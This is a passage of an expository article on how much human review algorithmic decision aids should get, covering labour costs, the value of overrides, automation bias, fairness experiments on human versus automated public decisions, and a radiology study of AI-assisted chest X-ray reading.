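# Human involvement and efficiency in algorithmic decision aids

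## What it costs to have a person assess every case

An algorithmic decision aid is a computer system that gives a score, prediction or recommendation to inform a decision about a particular case. Police forces use these systems to estimate who will reoffend, hospitals use them to read scans, and employment offices use them to judge which jobseekers would gain from a course. In most of these settings, a person still makes the final decision. Before deciding, that person may do anything from reading the whole file afresh to glancing at the screen. How much they review affects what the aid costs to run, how many errors get through, whether the people affected consider the procedure fair, and who is held responsible for a bad decision.

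In 2017 the police in Durham, in northern England, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided whether to charge suspects or release them onto a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the tool, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) describes this kind of arrangement as a chain in which an algorithm turns data into a recommendation and a human turns the recommendation into a decision. The officer can read the arrest report and the suspect's record and form an independent view of the risk in every case, whatever the score, or do this for a few suspects and follow the score for the rest.

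Under high human involvement, a person fully assesses every case, whatever the algorithm's output. Under low human involvement, a person assesses only some cases, and the algorithm's output decides the rest. Low involvement leads to substitution, where the algorithm's assessment replaces work a person would otherwise have done. It also leads to delegation, where the algorithm's output decides a case, either because a legal rule provides for it or because in practice nobody examines the case. Efficiency is the result an organisation gets per unit of human time and money. It rises when the same decisions take fewer hours, or when decisions get better without taking more hours. Labour saved and accuracy gained should be assessed separately, since a procedure can do well on one and badly on the other.

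The phrase "human in the loop" covers both high and low involvement, so it is nearly useless for estimating costs. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticize it for obscuring what people do when they work with machines. They find it more useful to distinguish systems in which the AI drives the inference and people intervene from systems in which people decide with AI assistance. Even that distinction doesn't specify how much work people do, since an officer who decides with AI assistance may spend half an hour on a suspect or ten seconds.

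### Two senses of "coincide"

In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, a survey experiment on government decisions, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) write that the drawback of high involvement is that human and algorithmic decision-making "always coincide", so there is "no real substitution". "Coincide" can mean either that both assessments take place in every case or that both reach the same result.

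The process loses efficiency because both the algorithm and an officer assess every case. An officer who reads every file spends the same hours however often the score matches the officer's own conclusion.

If an officer reads every case and always agrees with the algorithm's score, the hours spent reading have changed no decision and prevented no error, though they may have had other uses, such as giving the suspect someone who can explain the outcome. If the officer and the score disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, and the value of the reading depends on which. An agency that stops reading files saves the labour but no longer learns how often an officer would have disagreed, so it loses its running check on the algorithm unless it keeps assessing a sample.

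### The argument, and where it could fail

The case against assessing everything has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision aid saves labour only through human work that people no longer do.
2. High human involvement leaves that work in place.
3. So an organisation that insists on high human involvement forgoes the saving.

A hypothetical agency has 10,000 cases a year and spends 30 minutes fully assessing each one, which takes 5,000 hours. If it buys a decision aid but keeps every assessment, and staff also spend 2 minutes reading each output, the total rises by 333 hours, or about 7 per cent, to 5,333 hours. This doesn't include the price of the software. If a person instead assesses only one case in ten, at 32 minutes each, the total falls to 533 hours, almost nine tenths less than before the agency bought the aid.

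The argument could fail if the aid speeds the person up. The assessment would still happen but take less time, so the second premise would be only partly true. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that people who handed a single step of a task to AI worked 24.3 per cent faster than people without it. People who handed over the whole task worked 17.7 per cent slower, partly because they had to check, debug and correct the output. The tasks included work such as logo design, which is very different from judging a suspect, so the figures indicate only a range. The invented agency would need about 3,800 hours if its time per case fell by 24.3 per cent, and about 5,900 if it rose by 17.7 per cent.

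A saving of 1,200 hours is worthwhile, but it is far smaller than the saving from low involvement. To match that, staff would have to get through all 10,000 cases in 533 hours, or 3.2 minutes per case. Reading the output takes 2 of those minutes, and the remaining 72 seconds are too few to fully assess a file that needs half an hour. Working faster can recover part of the saving, but an agency that recovers all of it this way has in practice given up high involvement.

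Another reply accepts both premises but holds that the lost labour doesn't matter, because the person and the algorithm together are more accurate than the algorithm alone. Efficiency depends on results as well as hours, so this would be a good answer if the combination were generally more accurate. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled over 100 experiments and found that the combination performed, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Decision-making tasks showed losses by this measure. The combination also did worse when the AI was better than people, but showed gains when people were better than the AI.

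Those experiments mostly used older, non-generative systems. The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report that people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. An agency that now relies on people alone can therefore expect an aid to improve their decisions. If it already has the aid and is deciding whether staff should assess every case, the second comparison is the relevant one, and it shows that staff on average make decisions worse where the algorithm is the better judge.

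*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for why a person with more information would do worse than the machine. It models the benefit of an aid as the value of the new information it brings, minus a penalty for the way people use it. In this model, people treat the recommendation as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same evidence. For example, an officer who has read a list of previous convictions and then sees a high score based largely on them counts those convictions twice.

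The outcome depends on how much the person's evidence overlaps with the algorithm's. With little overlap, the assisted person does better than either alone until the algorithm is good enough to do better by itself. With moderate overlap, a weak algorithm makes the person's decisions worse, a stronger one makes the assisted person the best option, and an even stronger one does best alone. With heavy overlap, the assisted person is never the best option. These results assume that people do not get better at using the aid, which training might change.

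The model suggests that a human assessment adds most where the person has information the algorithm lacks, which is a reason to have people assess selected cases rather than all of them. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise attributes the main efficiency gains to assigning each case to the person or the AI, whichever handles it better, rather than to joint decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the labour, though they treat that finding as exploratory.

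If people refuse to accept a system without a person in it, the saving from leaving the person out was never available, and high involvement gives up nothing. The same can be true where the law requires a human decision. But this is an argument for including a person, which requires much less than a full assessment of every case. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) gave a human the final say over an algorithm's recommendation. The gap in perceived fairness between human and machine judging closed even with minimal scrutiny, though only partly for some groups of participants.

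### What a review is worth

Whether 5,000 hours of assessment are well spent depends on how often the person departs from the algorithm, and how often that is an improvement. An override is a human decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. Let d be the share of reviewed cases that end in an override, and p the share of overrides that are right. In a yes-or-no decision an override flips the answer, so a right override removes one error and a wrong override adds one. The net number of errors removed per reviewed case is therefore

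dp − d(1 − p) = d(2p − 1).

Suppose staff override 5 per cent of recommendations and are right in 60 per cent of those overrides. Over 10,000 cases they make 500 overrides, of which 300 correct an error and 200 introduce one. The agency ends up with 100 fewer errors, at a price of 50 hours of assessment for each. The price is very sensitive to p:

| Share of overrides that are right (p) | Errors removed | Errors added | Net errors avoided | Hours of assessment per error avoided |
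|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 450 | 50 | 400 | 12.5 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 250 | 0 | no errors avoided |
| 0.4 | 200 | 300 | −100 | errors increase |

The value is negative below one half, and the agency then spends 5,000 hours and ends up with more mistakes. The formula must be changed for decisions with three or more options, because an override can then replace one wrong answer with another.

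Is 50 hours too much? *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that answers this once somebody has put a cost on an error. Let q be the probability that the machine's output is correct, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review and r the probability of an error that remains after review. Accepting the output at once costs (1 − q)L on average. Reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is the cheaper course only if

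q < 1 − r − c/L.

The drop in the error rate, (1 − q) − r, equals d(2p − 1), so review is worthwhile when d(2p − 1) is greater than c/L. In the example the drop is 0.01, so the loss from an error must exceed the cost of 100 reviews, or 50 hours of staff time. A wrongful detention may well meet that threshold, but a small invoice mistake that the agency can correct later probably does not.

The same paper recommends that evaluators measure how often reviewers override correct outputs. This matters more as algorithms improve. If the algorithm in the example errs in 800 of its 10,000 cases, the staff catch 300 of the 800 errors (37.5 per cent) and spoil 200 of the 9,200 correct answers (about 2 per cent). If a new algorithm errs in only 200 cases and the staff catch and spoil answers at the same rates, they catch 75 errors and introduce about 213. The reviewers are as skilled as before, but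 they now do net harm because there are fewer errors to find and more correct answers to spoil.

Staff can avoid more errors per hour if the agency chooses which cases they review. If they review 1,000 cases at random, they avoid about 10 errors in 500 hours, which is still 50 hours per error. Suppose instead that they review the 1,000 cases in which the algorithm is least certain, override a quarter of its recommendations, and are right in 70 per cent of those overrides. They then avoid a net 100 errors, at 5 hours each. Selective automation applies this principle by letting the algorithm decide the cases in which it is confident and leaving the others to people. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) proposes a version in which the system accepts cases above an upper confidence threshold, rejects those below a lower one,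 and sends the rest to a reviewer. The paper's simulations show diminishing returns, with a region in which more review brings minimal benefit. The method depends on confidence scores that track the real chance of error, because reviewers never see the cases that the algorithm gets wrong with high confidence.

All of these calculations also depend on everyone agreeing on what a right decision is. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the person who decides individual cases from the person who chooses the algorithm and sets its goals. In an employment office, the policy-maker may want certain groups to improve their qualifications, while a caseworker reserves courses for whoever is most likely to find a job. In a test on a benchmark dataset, such a caseworker's overrides markedly changed the overall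 results even when their number was limited. The policy-maker would count some of those overrides as errors, though the caseworker would consider them corrections.

### Authority without assessment

An official may have the legal authority to reverse every recommendation an algorithm makes, yet examine almost none of the files. The official then delegates the decisions to the algorithm in practice but not in law, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach observe of their low-involvement scenario.

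Having the final say encourages a person to work, but less so when the algorithm is good. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who gives the final say either to a person or to an AI. The person can put effort into finding out which option is best, and the AI finds out on its own with probability E. The person's gain from a little more effort is proportional to 1 − βE if the person has the final say, where β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the AI's choice suits that person. If the AI has the final say, the gain is proportional to 1 − E, which is never larger.

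With the simplest cost of effort and β at 0.8, human effort is 0.6 under human authority and 0.5 under AI authority when the AI succeeds half the time. If the AI's success rate rises to 90 per cent, effort falls to 0.28 under human authority, less than half its earlier level, and to 0.10 under AI authority. Athey and colleagues call this danger "fall asleep at the wheel" and show that an employer who needs the human effort may rationally prefer a less reliable AI.

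Even a person who does assess each case can give the algorithm's output the wrong weight. Automation bias is giving the output more weight than its accuracy warrants, which lets through errors that a careful reader would have caught. Under-response is giving it too little weight, so that the person's overrides are too often wrong. The French data protection authority, CNIL, describes both faults in *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024). It calls under-response "aversion bias", the rejection of a system's suggestions on principle, and concludes that human intervention can worsen a system's results.

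Rubber-stamping is different because the official formally approves the output without assessing the case. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls the result "quasi-automation" and gives seven signs of it, which concern the operator's time, qualifications, legal liability, support, need to adapt to the system, access to information and actual power to change the outcome. Wagner cites the EU border agency's figure that a guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. At that pace, 10,000 cases would take about 33 hours, and the records would show a human decision in every one.

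Wagner also counts it as a warning sign if the operator rarely disagrees with the machine. This sign is weak on its own, because even a careful assessor will seldom override a very accurate algorithm. To tell whether an official assessed the cases or simply approved the algorithm's output, an auditor would have to check how long the official spent on each case and whether they opened the file.

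## Experiments on whether people accept machine decisions

Low human involvement saves labour only if people accept it. People who receive the decisions may appeal or refuse to comply if they think the procedure is unfair, and staff who distrust an aid may ignore it and assess the cases themselves. Researchers have mostly studied perceived fairness by asking people to rate procedures described on a screen. To study use, they let people choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person, then observe how they use it.

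### Four procedures in three settings

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited 1,598 people in the United States through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks, and asked each to judge one of four decision procedures. In the first, an official analysed the case material and decided without an algorithm. In the second and third, which had high and low human involvement, the official also had an algorithm's assessment and kept the final say. Participants in the low-involvement group read that the decision would "usually be based on the computer algorithm alone" and that the official would analyse only some cases. In the fourth, the algorithm decided and no official could override it.

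Each participant read about their procedure in three settings. In the first, a senior police officer decides whether to search everybody in a small area for weapons, based on the risk of violent assaults there. In the second, a school admissions board accepts or rejects an applicant based on their chance of graduating. In the third, a case manager assigns a refugee to the place where they are likely to find work. Participants rated the fairness of each procedure from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair) and how accurate they expected the assessment to be. They never learned how a case turned out, so the outcome could not affect their ratings.

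| Mean fairness rating | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| High involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Low involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Machine alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Across all settings, participants rated high human involvement as significantly fairer than every other procedure, and the machine alone as significantly less fair than all the others. The effects were small, with only 0.56 points between the highest and lowest average ratings. The significant differences correspond to correlations between 0.04 and 0.16, where researchers conventionally call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium. All four averages were above the midpoint of 4, so participants on the whole did not consider even the machine alone unfair.

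High involvement scored 0.36 points higher than low involvement. If low involvement meant reading one file in ten, high involvement would take the invented agency 4,800 more hours a year, because staff would read 9,000 more files at 32 minutes each (30 for the full assessment and 2 for reading the algorithm's output). Hermstrüwer and Langenbach acknowledge that high involvement "counteracts the efficiency promises of algorithmic decision aids". An agency might still choose it, because the research on procedural justice they draw on links perceived fairness to compliance with the law, and fewer disputes would save hours elsewhere. But the experiment did not measure appeals or compliance, so the 0.36 points cannot be converted into hours saved.

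### The part that accuracy plays

Participants expected high human involvement to be the most accurate procedure, rating it 5.20 on a 7-point accuracy scale, compared with 5.01 for low involvement, 4.90 for the human alone and 4.83 for the machine alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference in fairness these expectations explained. If a procedure raises the accuracy rating by a points, and each extra point of accuracy is associated with b extra points of fairness, the indirect effect is a × b. The direct effect is the difference in fairness between procedures that remains among people who gave the same accuracy rating. The total effect is the sum of the two.

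Participants considered high human involvement fairer than the official deciding alone, in considerable part because they expected it to get more cases right. Expected accuracy did not significantly explain why they considered the machine alone less fair than the official, since they expected the two to be about equally accurate.

People often wrongly believe that a person and an algorithm together are the most accurate, as Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments showed. An agency that published its error rates could therefore lose some of the perceived fairness it gains from high human involvement. If the dislike of full automation has little to do with errors, a more accurate algorithm will not remove it. The analysis is limited, however, because the researchers controlled which procedure people read about but not what they believed about its accuracy. Somebody who likes a procedure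 may call it both fair and accurate, and the analysis would then overestimate how much perceived accuracy affects perceived fairness.

### Whether low involvement is as acceptable as a human decision

For anyone trying to save labour, the most attractive result is that low human involvement was rated almost as fair (4.84) as a human deciding alone (4.89). The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.168), and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach interpret this as a sign that people accept some delegation. If they are right, an agency could give up most of its reading without seeming less fair than it does now.

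However, a non-significant difference does not prove equality. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach calculated that an experiment of this size, with an assumed 400 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.55, would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.27 points at a lenient 10 per cent significance level. On the same assumptions, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for low involvement runs from 0.26 points less fair than a human decision to 0.16 points fairer. A loss of 0.26 points would be as large as the whole gap between the human and the machine alone. The true interval is probably narrower, because each participant gave three ratings. To show that low involvement is as acceptable as a human decision, researchers would have to decide beforehand how big a loss matters and then rule out a loss of that size.

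The average also hides differences between settings that partly cancel out. Low involvement scored 0.23 points above the human in policing, 0.06 below in refugee placement and 0.29 below in school admissions. The school result is statistically significant (p = 0.004), so the claim of equal acceptability fails there.

In policing, participants rated an officer deciding alone no fairer than a machine deciding alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tentatively attribute this to a loss of trust in the police after repeated abuses, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020. They also cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested Black citizens were underrepresented in the force. Automating decisions therefore reduces perceived fairness less when the public distrusts an agency's officials.

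It is less clear why people wanted humans in school admissions. The decision may have seemed more important, or participants may have trusted a board more than a single official. The preference may not be stable, since students surveyed by Marcinkowski and colleagues thought university admissions by algorithm were fairer than admissions by committee. The type of task might explain some of these differences. Nagtegaal found that public employees thought human decisions were fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithmic decisions were fairer for simple ones.

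Participants expected low human involvement to be slightly more accurate than the human alone. Among people with the same expectations of accuracy, low involvement was rated somewhat lower than the human alone, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.067). The two were nearly tied overall, but low involvement might be rated lower if the public came to believe that the algorithm was no better than the officials.

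It is also unclear why low involvement scored 0.20 points higher than the machine alone. The two procedures differ both in whether an official assesses any cases and in whether an official may override the algorithm. If the right to override explains the lead, an agency could keep that lead while its officials read almost no cases, which Wagner calls quasi-automation. Participants also didn't learn how many cases "some" meant or how the official would choose them, so one person may have imagined half the files and another one in a hundred.

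Having humans review the cases in which the algorithm is least certain avoids the most errors per hour, but it may not make decisions seem fairer to the public. An earlier experiment by Yurrita and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived fairness between this arrangement and full automation. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wang and colleagues found no difference either, even though a human supervised every decision in their experiment. These null results need the same caution as the near-tie, but they don't support the idea that any human presence makes a procedure seem fairer.

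The results for courts were more favourable. Chen and colleagues, who include Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. According to an earlier abstract from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics, ACLE (2025), the judge gave the case either a thorough or a brief review. Participants were insensitive to the difference, whereas those in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study rated high involvement 0.36 points higher. This may be because a judge still looks at every case in a brief review, while under low involvement most cases get no human assessment. No experiment has directly compared brief review with low involvement.

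The hybrid procedure closed the fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn that if people cannot tell, or do not care, how hard the judge worked, nominal oversight may make a flawed algorithm look legitimate, which they call "human-washing". A high fairness rating is therefore poor evidence that the human review is sound.

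All these ratings come from people whom the decisions did not affect. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants how much they would want the procedure in a case that concerned them personally, and the answers followed much the same pattern as those for the general public. Imagining such a case is still different from being searched in the street or learning after a rejection that nobody had opened your file, though Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point to earlier tests in which vignette studies predicted real behaviour well. Their sample is a further limit, as 63 per cent were men and more than three quarters had a four-year college degree or a professional degree. They collected the answers before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and expect attitudes to change quickly, although Chen and colleagues' newer experiments still found that people consider machine judging less fair.

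### Getting people to use the aid

A decision aid can improve efficiency only if people use it, however fair the public considers it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can correct it, and whether their corrections help.

The 292 participants, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, predicted American high-school students' percentile ranks in a national maths test. A student at the 70th percentile had done better than 70 per cent of the others. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject, family background and the job the student hoped to have at 30. Each participant made 20 predictions and could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for the accuracy of one, which the researchers picked at random.

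Before each block of five profiles, participants chose whether to take estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They read that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Sele and Chugunova selected human estimates that differed from the model's by no more than 2 percentiles for any profile, so any preference had to come from the source rather than the quality of its estimates. One group of 108 people delegated the prediction completely, and the estimate they received counted as their answer. The other 184 people could adjust the estimate as much as they liked.

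Participants who delegated completely chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, and the share was 7 percentage points higher among those who could adjust. These results don't look like a general aversion to algorithms. They also fit earlier work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who devised the prediction task and found that people use an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can make even small corrections. The two groups are not perfectly comparable, because participants who could adjust knew they would receive the source they asked for only 60 per cent of the time, so their choice mattered less to them.

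The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentiles with full delegation and 18.0 with adjustment, a rise of about 3 per cent (p = 0.04). Participants changed 63 per cent of the estimates, or roughly 2,300.

Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment adjusted the algorithm's worst estimates slightly less often than the others, although catching the worst mistakes could have made their supervision worthwhile. They adjusted 60 per cent of the quarter of estimates with the largest errors, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64 per cent of the rest. When they did adjust, they moved the bad estimates less (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). They probably could not tell which estimates were bad because they saw the same facts as the algorithm. A student with a promising profile who did badly in the test would look promising to both. When the person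 and the algorithm share this much information, Amin and colleagues' model predicts that the assisted person is never the best option.

Participants also showed some automation bias. They adjusted the algorithm's estimates as often as the other person's, but their adjustments to the algorithm's were about 0.9 percentiles smaller, though the two sets of estimates were almost identical. Bad advice can also do harm when more is at stake than a maths score. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged mock defendants with the support of a supposed AI system, and incorrect support swayed their judgments.

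Letting people adjust an algorithm's estimates improves efficiency only if the increase in uptake saves more time than the adjusting takes. In this experiment, the alternative to the algorithm was another person's estimate, so choosing the algorithm meant replacing that person's estimate. Suppose the invented agency's managers sent 66 per cent of files to an algorithm that nobody could correct, or 73 per cent to one that staff could correct. If a full assessment takes 30 minutes, the higher uptake saves more time only if staff spend less than about 2.9 minutes on each file the algorithm handles. That is enough time to glance at an estimate and change it, but not to assess the case.

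People may be more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its predictions, even if they seldom do. An agency could then let staff make only small corrections, which would limit both the time they spend and the damage they do. Dietvorst and colleagues' result makes this plausible, but Sele and Chugunova did not test it because they set no limit on adjustments. Experts might also make better corrections than the students did, particularly if they have information about a case that the algorithm lacks. Sele and Chugunova's participants had no such information and no feedback on their accuracy, which may be why those who could adjust were more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, against 41) despite doing worse.

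People who are willing to use an algorithm also do not necessarily want algorithms to judge them. Sele and Chugunova's participants mostly chose the algorithm when their own bonus depended on it. They were evenly split on using algorithms for important decisions that affect a person, with an average of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 75 when they were asked whether a human should always monitor such decisions, and more than 30 per cent answered 100.

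### Whether something cheaper can buy fairness

If the public wants more than a bare machine decision, staff time is an expensive way to provide it. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested whether an explanation could partly replace human involvement. They showed three letters from public authorities to 4,250 people in Germany, using quotas to match the population by age, gender and education. The letters refused an asylum seeker's request to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place, and a student's application to a master's programme.

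Half of the letters ended with the signature of an official named Meyer. The rest contained a statement that the decision was fully automated. Henning and Langenbach also varied the reasons in five steps:

- no reason
- an empty formula, which mentioned only "the applicable regulations"
- the general rule behind the decision
- the rule and the cause of the refusal in this case, for example that the chosen daycare centres had no places left
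- the rule and a counterfactual, meaning a change that would have led to a different result, for example that the student would have got in with 10 credit points in biological psychology instead of 8

Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the treatment on 7-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two. They rated human decisions more than 0.47 points fairer than automated ones when given no reasons, the empty formula or only the general rule. The gap shrank to 0.17 points with an individual cause and 0.21 with a counterfactual, because individual reasons raised the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human ones.

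In the regression estimates, putting Meyer's signature on a refusal without reasons raised its rating by about 0.58 points. Giving an individual cause in an automated refusal raised its rating by about 1.2 points, roughly twice as much. Participants rated an automated refusal with an individual cause about 0.64 points higher than a human refusal without any reason. Once a computer can fill in the reason from the case data, including it takes almost no staff time per letter, though Henning and Langenbach did not measure costs. Participants did not learn how long Meyer had spent on the case, so the signature would have raised the rating just as much if Meyer had signed without reviewing it.

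Giving individual reasons did not always close the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions. In the daycare case, automated decisions with individual reasons were still rated significantly lower, by 0.26 to 0.36 points. In the university case, the gap was only 0.06 to 0.08 points. In the refugee case, it was 0.18 to 0.22 points and not statistically significant, which does not show that it was zero. An authority whose staff already give individual reasons would therefore still lose some perceived fairness by automating, at least in some fields.

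The empty formula told the recipient nothing, yet it raised the fairness rating of automated refusals by about 0.3 points and of human ones by about 0.4. An authority can therefore make its refusals seem slightly fairer with words that have no content, much as a court can with a review that has no substance. An individual reason is better because the recipient can check it. A student who reads that she has 8 credit points when she has 10 can object, and an official then has to look at her file. The people affected would in effect choose some of the cases for human assessment, and officials would use their time on decisions that someone has grounds to dispute.

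Giving individual reasons works only if the stated reason is the real one. The three refusals followed from simple rules, so a true reason fitted into a sentence. A prediction that a model derives from hundreds of variables may have no such reason, or it may have many equally true counterfactuals. Henning and Langenbach note that researchers have no settled way of choosing among them. Some counterfactuals are also useless to the recipient. The asylum seeker's letter explained that he could have moved if his wife or child had lived in Hamburg, which he can hardly arrange. German administrative law allows exceptions to the duty to give reasons when a decision is automated, even though individual reasons made the most difference for automated decisions.

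A hearing is another possible substitute. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people generally considered human judges fairer, but in some circumstances considered a robot court no less fair. Henning and Langenbach cite the study as evidence that a right to be heard makes people see automated decisions as fairer.

Other simple changes have had less effect. Yurrita and colleagues studied how a city might detect illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to tourists, then showed 223 participants a system that worked either automatically or with a human. They also varied whether the system used fixed rules or probabilities, and whether its data were public. Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a clear effect of its own on the decision-maker's perceived integrity. Adding a human improved the decision-maker's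 perceived ability and benevolence and, in an exploratory analysis, its perceived integrity. Participants who saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker also tended to give higher fairness ratings. This is some evidence that involving a person has benefits that a simpler model or more open data does not. But the study did not test a human deciding alone, or compare adding a human with giving a good explanation.

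Better results might also make up for a loss of human control. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) reports three experiments in which 841 people compared algorithms and human decision-makers for financial and romantic choices. The options differed in how much control participants kept and how much benefit they offered. Participants showed little sign of rejecting algorithms by default. Both control and benefits influenced their choices, and the weight given to each depended on the context.

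Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results make it doubtful that public agencies can gain acceptance for algorithms by making them more accurate, because participants gave lower ratings to the machine deciding alone without expecting it to be less accurate. An investor who dislikes an algorithm can also take their money to a human adviser, whereas a mother who needs a public daycare place has to accept the procedure her local authority uses.

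## Chest X-rays: radiologists who read every image with AI predictions

Unlike Sele and Chugunova's participants, radiologists train for years and often know things about a patient that an image model does not, so their full assessment is more likely to be worth the effort. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether professional radiologists read chest X-rays more accurately or quickly when they could see an AI's predictions. They released the first version in July 2023 and the latest in August 2026.

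Most of the 227 participants worked for companies that read images remotely for hospitals, and 33 were staff radiologists at VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare group. The X-rays came from 324 past patients at Stanford University's hospitals. The researchers showed the radiologists X-rays in four conditions: alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes.

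The predictions came from CheXpert, an image model published in 2019 and trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to give a probability for each of a list of conditions. Participants saw 50 example images with its predictions before they started. For each condition, they used a slider to give the probability that the patient had it, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

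In the largest group, 159 radiologists each read X-rays from 60 different patients, 15 in each of the four conditions. The VinMec radiologists read the same 60 patients' X-rays in every condition, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays first without the AI and then with it. The last two designs let the researchers compare a radiologist's estimates for the same image with and without the AI.

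### What counts as a correct reading

Most of these conditions have no definitive test. Where a test exists, doctors tend to order it only if a radiologist suspects something, so hospital records contain little information about the patients whose radiologist saw nothing. Agarwal and colleagues instead asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, to read all 324 cases with the clinical history. They counted a finding as present if the average of the five specialists' probabilities was above 50 per cent.

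"Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with five experts. If all five missed a tumour, a radiologist who spotted it would be marked wrong. In roughly three in ten judgements, the experts' average was not clearly different from 50 per cent, but the standard still recorded a yes or a no.

The AI's ranking depends heavily on the standard used to judge accuracy. When the five experts set the standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the researchers replaced the experts with the average of the other participants, it was more accurate than only 43 to 48 per cent. The effect of showing radiologists the predictions varied less, from slightly harmful to slightly helpful across the alternative standards. The finding that the predictions did little for the average radiologist is therefore more secure than the finding that the AI was better than most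 of them.

### No gain on average

The 78 per cent figure is based on the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85. A statistical combination of its output and the radiologist's own estimate scored 0.88, so each contained some information that the other lacked. The AI beat 69 per cent of radiologists on airspace opacity but only 43 per cent on pneumothorax, a collapsed lung.

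| Average effect | Baseline | AI predictions | Clinical history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the AI's probability | 0.212 | −0.040 | −0.001 |
| Distance from the expert standard | 0.226 | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Seconds per patient | 154 | +5.9 | +8.1 |

When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to its output. Their distance from the experts' answer changed by 0.003, which is not statistically significant. Access to clinical history reduced that distance by 4 per cent.

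The AI predictions also slowed the radiologists by about 4 per cent. At that rate, reading X-rays for 10,000 patients would take about 445 hours with the aid and 429 without it. Most participants earned a fixed amount per patient, so they had a reason to work quickly. With radiologists reading every image, the aid saved no labour and, on average, did not improve accuracy.

The AI predictions had large effects in opposite directions, which roughly cancelled out on average. When the AI put the probability of a finding below 20 per cent, radiologists who saw its prediction did better than those who did not. When its prediction was in the middle of the scale, they did worse. Radiologists who had been unsure also did better with the aid, while those who had been confident that nothing was there did worse. In all, 48 per cent of the radiologists improved with it.

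### Two errors in using the prediction

More information should not make a decision worse if the person uses it correctly. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their estimates:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

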